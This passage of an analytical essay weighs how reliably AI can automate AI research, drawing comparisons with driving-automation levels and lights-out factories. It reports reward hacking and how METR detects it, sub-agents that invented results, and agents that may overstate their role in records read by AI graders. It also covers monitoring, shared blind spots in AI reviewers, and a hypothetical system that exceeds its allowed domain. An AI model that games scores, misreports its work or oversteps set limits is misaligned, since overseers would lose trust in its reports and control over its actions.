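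The cost of a check includes the other work the reviewer could have done. If reviewers are so busy that each check costs $400 in neglected work, the required reliability for a $50,000 loss falls from 99.5% to 99%. It also falls when reviewers get careless. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that people who watch a competent automated process stop double-checking it after the first few rounds. If they caught only 20% of errors, checking against a $50,000 loss would stop being worthwhile at 98%. A company may therefore find that checking is no longer worthwhile because its AI has improved or because its reviewers have stopped paying attention.

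The company also has to find out how reliable its AI is. If it thoroughly checks a random sample of n pieces of work and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Establishing 99.5% reliability would take about 600 error-free checks and cost $120,000. Establishing 99.9995% would take 600,000 and cost $120 million, more than the cost of two of the training runs the checks were meant to protect. No company makes anywhere near that many decisions about $50 million runs, so the company can't establish from a track record that AI is reliable enough to make those decisions unchecked.

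However, a check can be worth paying for even if research would hardly suffer without it. Suppose AI makes the right decision about these training runs 99.9% of the time. Each $200 check saves $40,000 on average, but without the checks the company would lose only one extra run in 1,250. Cotra's removal test is much easier to pass than a test of whether checks are worth their cost. Suppose every successful run is equally valuable, failed runs are worthless, and people contribute only by catching and correcting errors. Removing the people would then slow progress by 25% only if the AI got about 29% of the decisions wrong. AI that was right 71% of the time could therefore pass her test, but the company would have reason to keep checking until it was right 99.9995% of the time.

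### Errors over many steps

Errors add up over a long project. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the project, it will complete a 100-step project about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such projects, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

This assumes that the AI never fixes a mistake. If it noticed and fixed nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 would leave an unfixed mistake, and it would complete about 90% of the projects. Learning to notice and fix its own mistakes can therefore help as much as making far fewer.

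The same reasoning can turn a time horizon into a rough estimate of reliability. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, the model's chance of completing a task of t hours would be 0.5^(t/16). Its 80% horizon would then be about 5 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes, which might be the longest task it could be trusted to do.

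METR's measurements suggest that even this is too optimistic. Its standard model uses a different curve, on which the horizon at a success rate p is

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. A constant risk would have predicted almost four.

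Part of the gap may be due to METR's choice of curve. METR (2026) found that models sometimes fail very easy tasks, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon. When it altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the 50% horizon fell. The table compares the results, with 99% horizons calculated from the formulas above.

| Basis for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
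|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's standard curve | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | under half a minute |
| METR's curve, altered data | 9 hours | just over 2 hours | about 4 minutes |

If the risk of failure were constant, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours. That is still too high for the altered data, though by much less than for the original data.

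AI's risk of failure probably isn't constant for each minute of a task, because the kind of task matters as well as its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take people two minutes. If the risk per minute were constant, AI would be exposed to it for 15 times as long on the longer tasks.

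A company that knew in advance which tasks its AI always got right could leave those unchecked and review the others. But the AI may not be able to identify those tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests on standard benchmarks, the best models were still poor at judging whether they had succeeded.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that nothing about reliable performance can be inferred from a 50% success rate, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on statistical choices and on any faulty tasks. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability. If they doubled every four months, they would take about two years to grow from 14 minutes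 to 16 hours.

### Why research is hard to check

Much of AI research is harder to check than METR's tasks, which a computer can score, partly because the results come slowly. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can require a training run that lasts for months. A check may cost far more than $200. If confirming a result took $20,000 of computing power and a wrong result would cost $50,000, the check would cost more than it saved on average once the AI was right more than 60% of the time. So a company might reasonably leave some hard-to-check work unchecked, even if it contained many errors.

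Other work has no answer key. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added new tasks to METR's evaluations of AI models, including one in which models had to design AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff didn't consider any of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Only people who knew what a good evaluation looked like could have discovered that these weren't useful.

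Even with a clear measure of success, a wrong finding can look convincing. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to try to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful verification showed that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

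False discoveries like these become a serious problem when AI tests large numbers of ideas. Suppose that agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work, and that 80% of the good ideas pass the test but so do 5% of the useless ones. The agents would report 16 good ideas and 49 useless ones, so three-quarters of their discoveries would be false. Testing those 65 ideas again would leave about 13 good ones and two useless ones, provided the same fluke didn't affect both tests. This second round takes little compute on small models but a lot on large ones.

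AI systems may also raise a score without doing the work the score is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people examine the suspicious runs. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation could in theory take about a day, but the evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these checks.

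### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do research that a computer cannot score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike the data it was designed for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

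The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to deal with a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about the engineering beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

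But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas. They then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and one agent stopped exploring after five hours although it had planned to spend 42. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, except that it used up its money in just over two days.

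Each agent could send its paper to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished document. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. Because they couldn't fix the faults the reviewer found, the loss avoided, L in the checking formula, was close to zero. A company that replaced its human reviewers with AI might therefore still need people to act on the reviews.

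Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the test with stronger models, including Opus 5. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on steady work to improve a clear score.

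### More code than people can review

Human code review has become a bottleneck outside Anthropic too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

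The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company relied increasingly on AI reviewers:

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

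Code quality didn't visibly decline. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But as He and colleagues point out, these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

By the end, nearly a third of the changes received no human review. Reviewers' time had run short, which made each check harder to fit in, and the company let reviews lapse without first establishing that its AI was reliable enough. The developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe similar pressure, and the study warns that it can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

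Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes per quarter in open-source AI research projects. Human reviewers wrote fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even on changes that showed no sign of AI use. This is only suggestive evidence that reviewers are paying less attention, because the code may also have needed less correction.

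People also correct AI before it has finished its work. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months before its September report involved at least one human intervention. If, for example, the agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks and people intervened in half of those successes, the agents would have completed 30% of the tasks alone. Their unaided success rate could be anywhere between 30% and 60%, because some of the interventions may have been unnecessary. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded those the classifier was uncertain about, which probably removed some of the work that was hardest to check.

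The mismatch could become far greater. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write about 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Reviewers could check a random sample to estimate how often the agents made errors, but the errors outside the sample would remain.

### Can AI check AI?

Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, concludes from this mismatch that people shouldn't be the ones who check AI's work. The software company StrongDM has adopted this as policy. *Level Up!* reports that the company's instructions to its agents include the sentence "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

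There is some evidence that AI reviewers are useful. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic also ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's website for using Claude. The engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. But this doesn't show how many of Claude's own mistakes another copy of Claude would catch, and copies of a model may well overlook the same things.

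Suppose each AI reviewer catches 80% of errors. If reviewers missed errors independently, three of them would together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose one error in ten is of a kind the model can't recognise, so every copy misses it. Each reviewer still catches 80% of all errors, but three together miss about 10%, and adding another hundred copies would barely help. A person who could recognise these errors would be much more valuable than one more AI reviewer, even if the person caught fewer errors overall.

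The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gives mixed evidence on whether AI systems can check each other's work. Agents helping with the research invented or misrepresented results five times, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught it. The AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults that the human experts considered most serious, but they listed these alongside minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents' own reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

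Shared mistakes could also distort the figures that companies use to decide how much to trust their AI. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged whether each session had succeeded. If the Claude judging the sessions missed the same errors as the Claude doing the work, the true success rate was below 76%.

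One reply is that human science tolerates many errors too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. The conference doesn't expect its reviewers to verify every line. Even on trivial tasks, people fail about once in every 100 to 200 attempts, according to research that METR cites. Nobody could reach 99.9995% reliability alone, so it would be unfair to demand it of AI before it replaced a human decision-maker. AI would only have to do as well as the people and checks it replaced.

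The reply is persuasive for most research papers, because a wrong result that nobody uses does little damage. It is weaker for a decision that commits a company to a $50 million training run. In human science, when a result matters, other groups also try to build on it, often with different methods and assumptions, and may discover that it is wrong. A fully automated system might lack this protection, because if every group relied on copies of the same model, they could all miss the error.

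## What can the levels of driving automation teach?

Car makers had to decide who takes over from a failing machine well before AI companies did. The usual terms for driving automation come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, a worldwide association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014 and wrote the 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization. The levels run from 0 to 5 and depend on who drives, who handles a failure, and where the system can work.

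### Who drives and who takes over

SAE International defines the *dynamic driving task* as everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, including steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to other road users, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include deciding when to travel or where to go, so a car can reach the top level even if a passenger picks every destination. Similarly, AI could do all of an AI company's research while the owners kept stating what they wanted from it.

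| Level | Name | Who drives | Who copes with a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | A person | A person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | A person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed, while a person watches the road | A person | Limited conditions |
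| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person who is ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | Limited conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | No set limits |

At level 3, a person can stop watching the road but has to start driving again when the system requests it. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails, the system must reach what SAE International calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. For example, a level 4 taxi with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. A system that could do this only where there was a clear shoulder would still be level 3, because a person would have to take over everywhere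 else.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as a mapped city centre or a traffic jam on a motorway. A level 4 car that reaches the edge of its domain has to stop safely if nobody takes the wheel. A level 5 car does the same driving and handles its own failures in the same way, and differs only in that its domain has no limits. Within its domain, a level 4 car might even drive better than a level 5 car.

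SAE International assigns levels to features rather than whole cars, so one car might park itself at level 4 and drive on the motorway at level 2. The levels also describe what people are supposed to do, whether or not they do it, so someone who ignores the road while a level 1 system controls the speed is still the driver.

### Seventy helpers for 3,000 taxis

Driverless taxis still get help from people working remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for requests.

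Waymo's remote assistance agents don't watch the cars continuously. The driving software sends them a request when it needs information, and it can use or reject their advice. SAE International lists remote assistance as a fleet operation, like dispatching and repairing cars, and separates it from the driving task, so an agent who tells a car which lane is open isn't driving it.

A person who steers or brakes a car from a distance is driving it, however capable the car may be the rest of the time. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress its staff have never driven its cars remotely. Some of them can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says this has happened only in training. According to techyes, Tesla has acknowledged that its remote workers occasionally drive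 cars at up to 10 miles an hour, which the company calls a last resort.

Human Progress takes Waymo's ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts it with the one remote operator for every three cars that Chinese regulators long required. That seems right but incomplete. The office of Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, argues in its *Remote Back Seat Operators (RAOs) report* that the use of remote staff raises questions about how autonomous the cars are. Markey had asked seven companies how often people intervene, among other things. In Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), he accuses the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency."

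Even with those figures, we couldn't tell from a car's level how well the service would manage without its helpers, because level 4 guarantees that a car will stop safely, not that it will finish the trip. Each Waymo car gives about 133 rides a week. If all the helpers left, and one ride in 100 ended with the car stopped and unable to continue without a person's help, about 74% of the fleet would be stuck within a week (1 − 0.99^133). Every car would have behaved as a level 4 car should, yet the removal loss would soon approach 100%. A research system could likewise do all its work alone, stop safely whenever it failed, and still leave its company unable to pass Cotra's removal test.

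### Epoch AI's scale

Epoch AI rates the automation of AI research on a scale that also runs from 0 to 5. It modelled its list of tasks on O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything they do.

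Epoch AI's list divides its 60-odd tasks into six categories, each with inputs and outputs. "Run", for example, starts with inputs such as a benchmark and its supporting software, and ends with a set of results. Its three subcategories are monitoring training runs, keeping the clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by stage of training instead, but then tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared several times.

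The institute rated how far it thinks current AI automates each task. In the table, "AL" stands for automation level, the label Anthropic uses.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
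| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve results |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt, and it invites corrections. It adds that even with a perfect list, someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each task. It also doesn't know which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion.

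The same number means different things on the two scales. People supervise AL4 work and correct it along the way, whereas a driving system that needs a supervisor is at level 2 at most. The comparison is loose, because someone supervising an agent can look away for an hour and a driver can't. But the nearest equivalent to a driverless taxi is AL5, so a company whose AI had reached only AL4 on every task would still need people to supervise the work.

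The steps between numbered levels can also differ enormously in size and in kind, although the numbering suggests they are equal. OEM Off-Highway, a trade publication, introduced the first edition of the driving standard with the phrase "step-wise progression." A research task that takes a person ten hours without AI might need seven hours of her time at AL2, four at AL3, one at AL4 and none at AL5. The last step saves one hour while the two before it save three each, but only the last step lets the task continue after she has left. It may also take the longest to achieve, as the last 1% of cases did for Waymo.

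Another weakness of both scales is that they rate the division of labour, not the quality of the result. SAE International bases its levels on the role each party is designed to have, so a level 4 system could drive badly. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had hardly any human help, which would put them near the top of Epoch AI's scale, but experts rejected both of the agents' papers. The problem is smaller when the ratings come from a company's everyday work, because researchers would probably stop delegating tasks to agents whose results they had to throw away, though they might still accept barely adequate work.

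### How Anthropic rated its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic applied the scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces measures of how much AI research and development AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The first is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does, and separate Claude graders assigned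 the automation levels.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, which is AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reported that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3.

IT之家 gives no weights for the categories, and weights could change the result a great deal. If every category at the finest level counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of the 378. Counted by task, Claude's share would be 60% if those 98 were common chores that made up 9,000 of the 15,000 tasks, and 10% if they were rarer ones that made up only 1,500.

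Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If the graders mistook one AL3 task in ten for AL4, the true share at AL4 in August would be about 19% instead of 26%. But if half the work was at AL3 in February, the same error rate would have produced a reading of at least 5% that month, and Anthropic reported less than 1%. A constant bias therefore can't explain much of the rise, assuming that the same graders rated both months. A growing bias could explain more of it, for example if agents now write more of the records that the graders read and overstate their part in the work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor the index, which would help to settle how much of the rise is due to bias.

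Another difficulty is that the list of tasks dates from July, so it may include work that the company took on only because agents made it easy. For this reason, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog considers the fraction of work done by AI a nearly useless measure. That is too harsh, since a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. But the rise doesn't show that a quarter of the researchers' former work now needs only supervision.

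The index also doesn't show that Claude could lead a quarter of all projects from start to finish, because a project involves many tasks. Suppose each of Epoch AI's six categories contributes one task to a project, and Claude leads 26% of the tasks in each category. If those tasks were spread at random across projects, Claude would lead all six in only about three projects out of 10,000 (0.26^6). If they were concentrated in the same projects, it would lead all six in 26% of them. The index would be the same in both cases, though people would notice a big difference in how the company worked.

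Some of the work that remains for people is coordinating the tasks that AI does. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents, which individual employees direct, worked six hours in August for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they have started to build tools for keeping track of agents instead. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Waymo's helpers can each cover 43 cars partly because a taxi ride seldom depends on what another taxi has just done, whereas in research somebody has to combine the results of different tasks.

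### An operational design domain for research

AL5 has no stated domain. Epoch AI rates each task separately, which limits a rating to one kind of work, but the conditions can matter as much as the task. An agent might be able to look after a small training run alone but need a person for one that costs $50 million. AL5 also has no stated fallback. OpenAI's agents monitor training runs successfully without help 79% of the time, and a reader couldn't tell from a rating of "autonomous" whether the other 21% ended in a safe stop or a ruined run.

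A company could avoid both gaps by publishing an operational design domain for its research system. The table shows a draft for Cedar, an imaginary system at a company that runs 1,000 research projects a year. The last column gives an invented figure for the share of those projects that would meet each condition.

| Condition | Cedar's limit | Projects that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Training methods and data for language models | 70% |
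| Compute scale | At most $20,000 of computing power per experiment | 80% |
| Task length | Up to two weeks of a skilled researcher's time | 80% |
| Kind of feedback | A test that a computer can score within a day | 60% |
| Permitted actions | Running its own experiments on a separate cluster, with no internet access and no way to change released models | 90% |

Each condition holds for most projects, but if the conditions are independent, only 24% of projects meet all five (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 242 projects a year.

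The domain also needs a fallback. For Cedar, a safe stop could mean halting its experiments, saving any partly trained models, freeing the chips, and leaving a record of what it tried and why it stopped.

In one project, Cedar investigates whether adding computer-checked proofs to the training text makes a small model better at mathematics. It runs 30 experiments at $5,000 each, finds a mix that raises the score by two points, and repeats the experiment to confirm the gain. The obvious next step is to try the mix on a much larger model, which would cost $400,000 and is therefore outside the domain. What happens next depends on Cedar's level, if one borrows the levels for cars:

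- **Level 2:** a researcher has been following the work all along and decides what to do.
- **Level 3:** she has been free to ignore the project, but Cedar now calls her and she has to take over.
- **Level 4:** Cedar stops safely, files its report and starts another project.
- **Level 5:** Cedar runs the larger experiment itself, as it would any experiment that human researchers could run.

At level 4, it wouldn't matter if nobody read the report for a month. How long Cedar could run before anyone had to check on it would depend mainly on how many suitable projects were waiting. One might also compare unattended factories by how long they can run without a check.

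Stopping is usually easier in research than on a motorway, because a paused experiment on a small model endangers nobody. That makes level 3 more practical, since a researcher might have a day to take over where a driver has a few seconds. But some research is expensive to interrupt. Pausing a three-month, $50 million training run wastes roughly $550,000 a day if its chips sit idle. Some actions can't be undone, such as releasing a model's weights to the public. A cautious company would therefore let its system take only actions it could abandon halfway without serious harm.

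Cedar also has to recognise when it is leaving its domain. This is easy for limits on computing power, because software can block an experiment that would use too much. Software can enforce permissions in a similar way. Anthropic already has a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one action in 47,000.

Feedback is harder. The small model in Cedar's project might have learned to imitate the layout of a proof without getting any better at mathematics. The computer would keep reporting higher scores even though the test no longer measured what the company cared about. The project would still seem to meet the condition, so Cedar would continue when it should have stopped. To guard against this, the company could keep a second test that Cedar never sees and halt the project if the two sets of scores diverge.

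A level 4 rating would also mean little without the share of research that the domain covers. A company could bring almost any system up to level 4 by narrowing its domain until only the easiest projects were left. With 242 projects out of 1,000, Cedar would get the same rating as a rival with 950. Even knowing the share wouldn't settle the removal test, because if the ideas for Cedar's projects came from the 758 that people do, Cedar would run out of work some time after those people left.

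Publishing the conditions separately would show what keeps people in the process. If Cedar's successor could handle experiments of any size, with the other limits unchanged, its domain would grow by about 60 projects a year. If it could instead work without quick, computer-scored feedback, its domain would grow by about 161.

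## What do factories that run without people show?

Some factories already run through the night with nobody at the machines. Engineers call them *lights-out* factories because robots can work in the dark. People usually still work in these factories. Assembly's *Lights-Out Automation*, a trade magazine article, gives a strict definition, under which no human hand touches the product at any stage. It adds that some observers require only that there are no operators, which allows for people who repair machines or inspect products. TWI's *What is and why operate a lights-out factory* gives an even looser definition, under which a factory need only be unmanned "for a large part of its operating time".

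Claims of full automation in manufacturing are about a century old. In the early 1920s the A.O. Smith Corporation opened a factory in Milwaukee that Assembly calls the first fully automated plant in the world. It made up to 10,000 car frames a day with 180 operators, whereas 2,000 people had made 3,000 a day by hand. Output per person rose about 37-fold, but the plant presumably could not have made frames without its operators.

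### Robots, shavers and phones

FANUC, a Japanese company that makes industrial robots, uses more than 4,000 of them in its own factories, some to build more robots. Machining, in which machine tools cut metal parts to shape, runs longest without people. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, it can run unattended for long hours, including nights and weekends. In other parts of the factories, people work beside robots to assemble spindles and heavy parts.

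Assembly reports that one FANUC factory can build robots lights-out, or without operators, for up to 600 hours (25 days). But people are there for routine maintenance and in case something goes wrong, so the figure doesn't show how long the factory could run empty. Tilley, in *Automation, robotics, and the factory of the future*, says a FANUC plant in Oshino has a staff of four per shift. In Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021), the head of FANUC Europe says that most people in the company's factories are engineers "behind the scenes", who get an alarm on their phones when a machine has a problem. FANUC runs its factories partly to show customers what its robots can do, so it has a reason to play down the human work.

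Philips makes electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands, on lines that run three shifts a day, 365 days a year. How many people this takes depends on who is counting:

- Tilley counts nine production workers, outnumbered by robots more than 14 to one.
- China Daily's *Skilled work, without the worker* (2012) gives several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a plant in the Chinese city of Zhuhai.
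- Industrial Automation India's *A Future-Proof Assembly Concept for High-End Razors* credits the plant's 1,500 employees with making close to eight million shavers a year.

The counts may come from different years, but most of the gap is probably due to different boundaries, as with the software and company boundaries in AI research. *Assembly* describes the line as having no human workers except several quality specialists at the end. The lines run round the clock, but people work every shift, so Drachten doesn't show how long the lines could run without them.

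Xiaomi's factory in Changping, near Beijing, can make about ten million phones a year. When it opened fully in July 2024, the company's founder, Lei Jun, announced that "100% of the key processes are automated" (New Atlas, 2024). Xiaomi's own figure for the whole production line, not just the key processes, is 81%, with a few people left for supervision and maintenance, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*. VnExpress' *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* reports that people also load components into the machines that make circuit boards and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. If nobody loaded components, the robots would run out of work however much of the line was automated, so the 81% figure doesn't show whether the factory could run alone for an hour or a month.

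### Tesla and General Motors retreat

In 2018 Tesla was struggling to make enough of its Model 3 cars. It told shareholders in its *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018) that it had made a mistake by adding "too much automation too quickly". It brought in manual or semi-automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moves materials, and two steps of general assembly, where a car gets its seats and wheels. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors, "We automated some pretty silly things," according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). For example, a robot placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs.

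Tesla's retreat from automation was narrow, since stamping, welding and painting stayed highly automated and the company called the manual steps temporary. It also built another assembly line, laid out much like the lines for its older models. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 2Q* (2018) reports that the new line roughly matched the one it supplemented in quality and production costs. Excluding components, general assembly made up only about 3% of the car's cost, so even perfect robots could have saved little money there.

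General Motors had tried something similar at its Vanguard axle plant in Michigan, which had 42 hourly workers on two shifts and none on the third. *‘Learning laboratory’ aims to perfect automation concepts* (Kochan, 1988) reported that the $52 million project's machining area was fully operational but its assembly area had barely reached the trial stage. The plant closed in 1992 without ever becoming a complete lights-out factory. As at FANUC, machining was easier to run without people than assembly.

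### The work that remains

Most of the work left for people in these factories falls into five classes, each with a rough counterpart in AI research.

| Class | In a factory | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Cleaning and repairing machines | Replacing failed chips and updating software |
| Exceptions | Responding to an alarm | Finding out why a training run crashed |
| Changeover | Refitting a line for a new shaver | Adapting code and tests to a new kind of model |
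| Quality control | Inspecting finished products | Judging whether a result is real |
| Design | Developing the next product and the line that will make it | Deciding what to investigate and how |

Loading components at Xiaomi is ordinary production work and is in none of these classes. The company has left it to people, perhaps because a robot would cost more.

FANUC has automated some work in the first three classes. Devices in its sheet metal factory clean the dies (the tools that shape the metal), and its motor parts factory automatically changes the jaws that hold a part in a lathe and tops up the cutting fluid. At its Tsukuba machining factory, if a robot's camera fails to find a part, the robot tries again without stopping the line. Quality control has been harder to automate. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes everything there as automated "from input to output", but lists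 visual inspection and the inspection of screws as continuing challenges.

Changeover remains difficult at Drachten, because the measures that make the lines reliable also make them inflexible. EFFRA's *Consumer goods sector*, a page on European research projects, reports that the order of steps on the shaver lines can't vary and that the parts can differ only slightly in shape. A supplier of the plant's part feeders says that the feeders can learn to handle a new part in only a few minutes. Both accounts can be true, because the feeder is only one component of the line.

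Automation has changed design the least. At FANUC, robots have made sheet metal cabinets for over two decades, but engineers still work out how the robots should make them. The company opened its sheet metal factory in 2000 as its first attempt at full automation, and small stoppages kept interrupting production. It changed the layout for a second building in 2011, added inspections in a third in 2016, and has been renewing the first since 2022. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* gives the current aim as running for long hours "with minimal staff", which is less than full automation.

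When a production line loses its operators, some of the work moves to engineers, equipment suppliers and research centres. Philips develops its shavers on the same site at Drachten, but it could move development to another country without changing the line. Counting only the people beside the machines would therefore miss much of a factory's dependence on people.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a plant may make the work harder for the people who remain. Her paper is mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, where operators monitor a continuous process.

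Her argument begins with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They usually have to monitor the machines and take over when something goes wrong.

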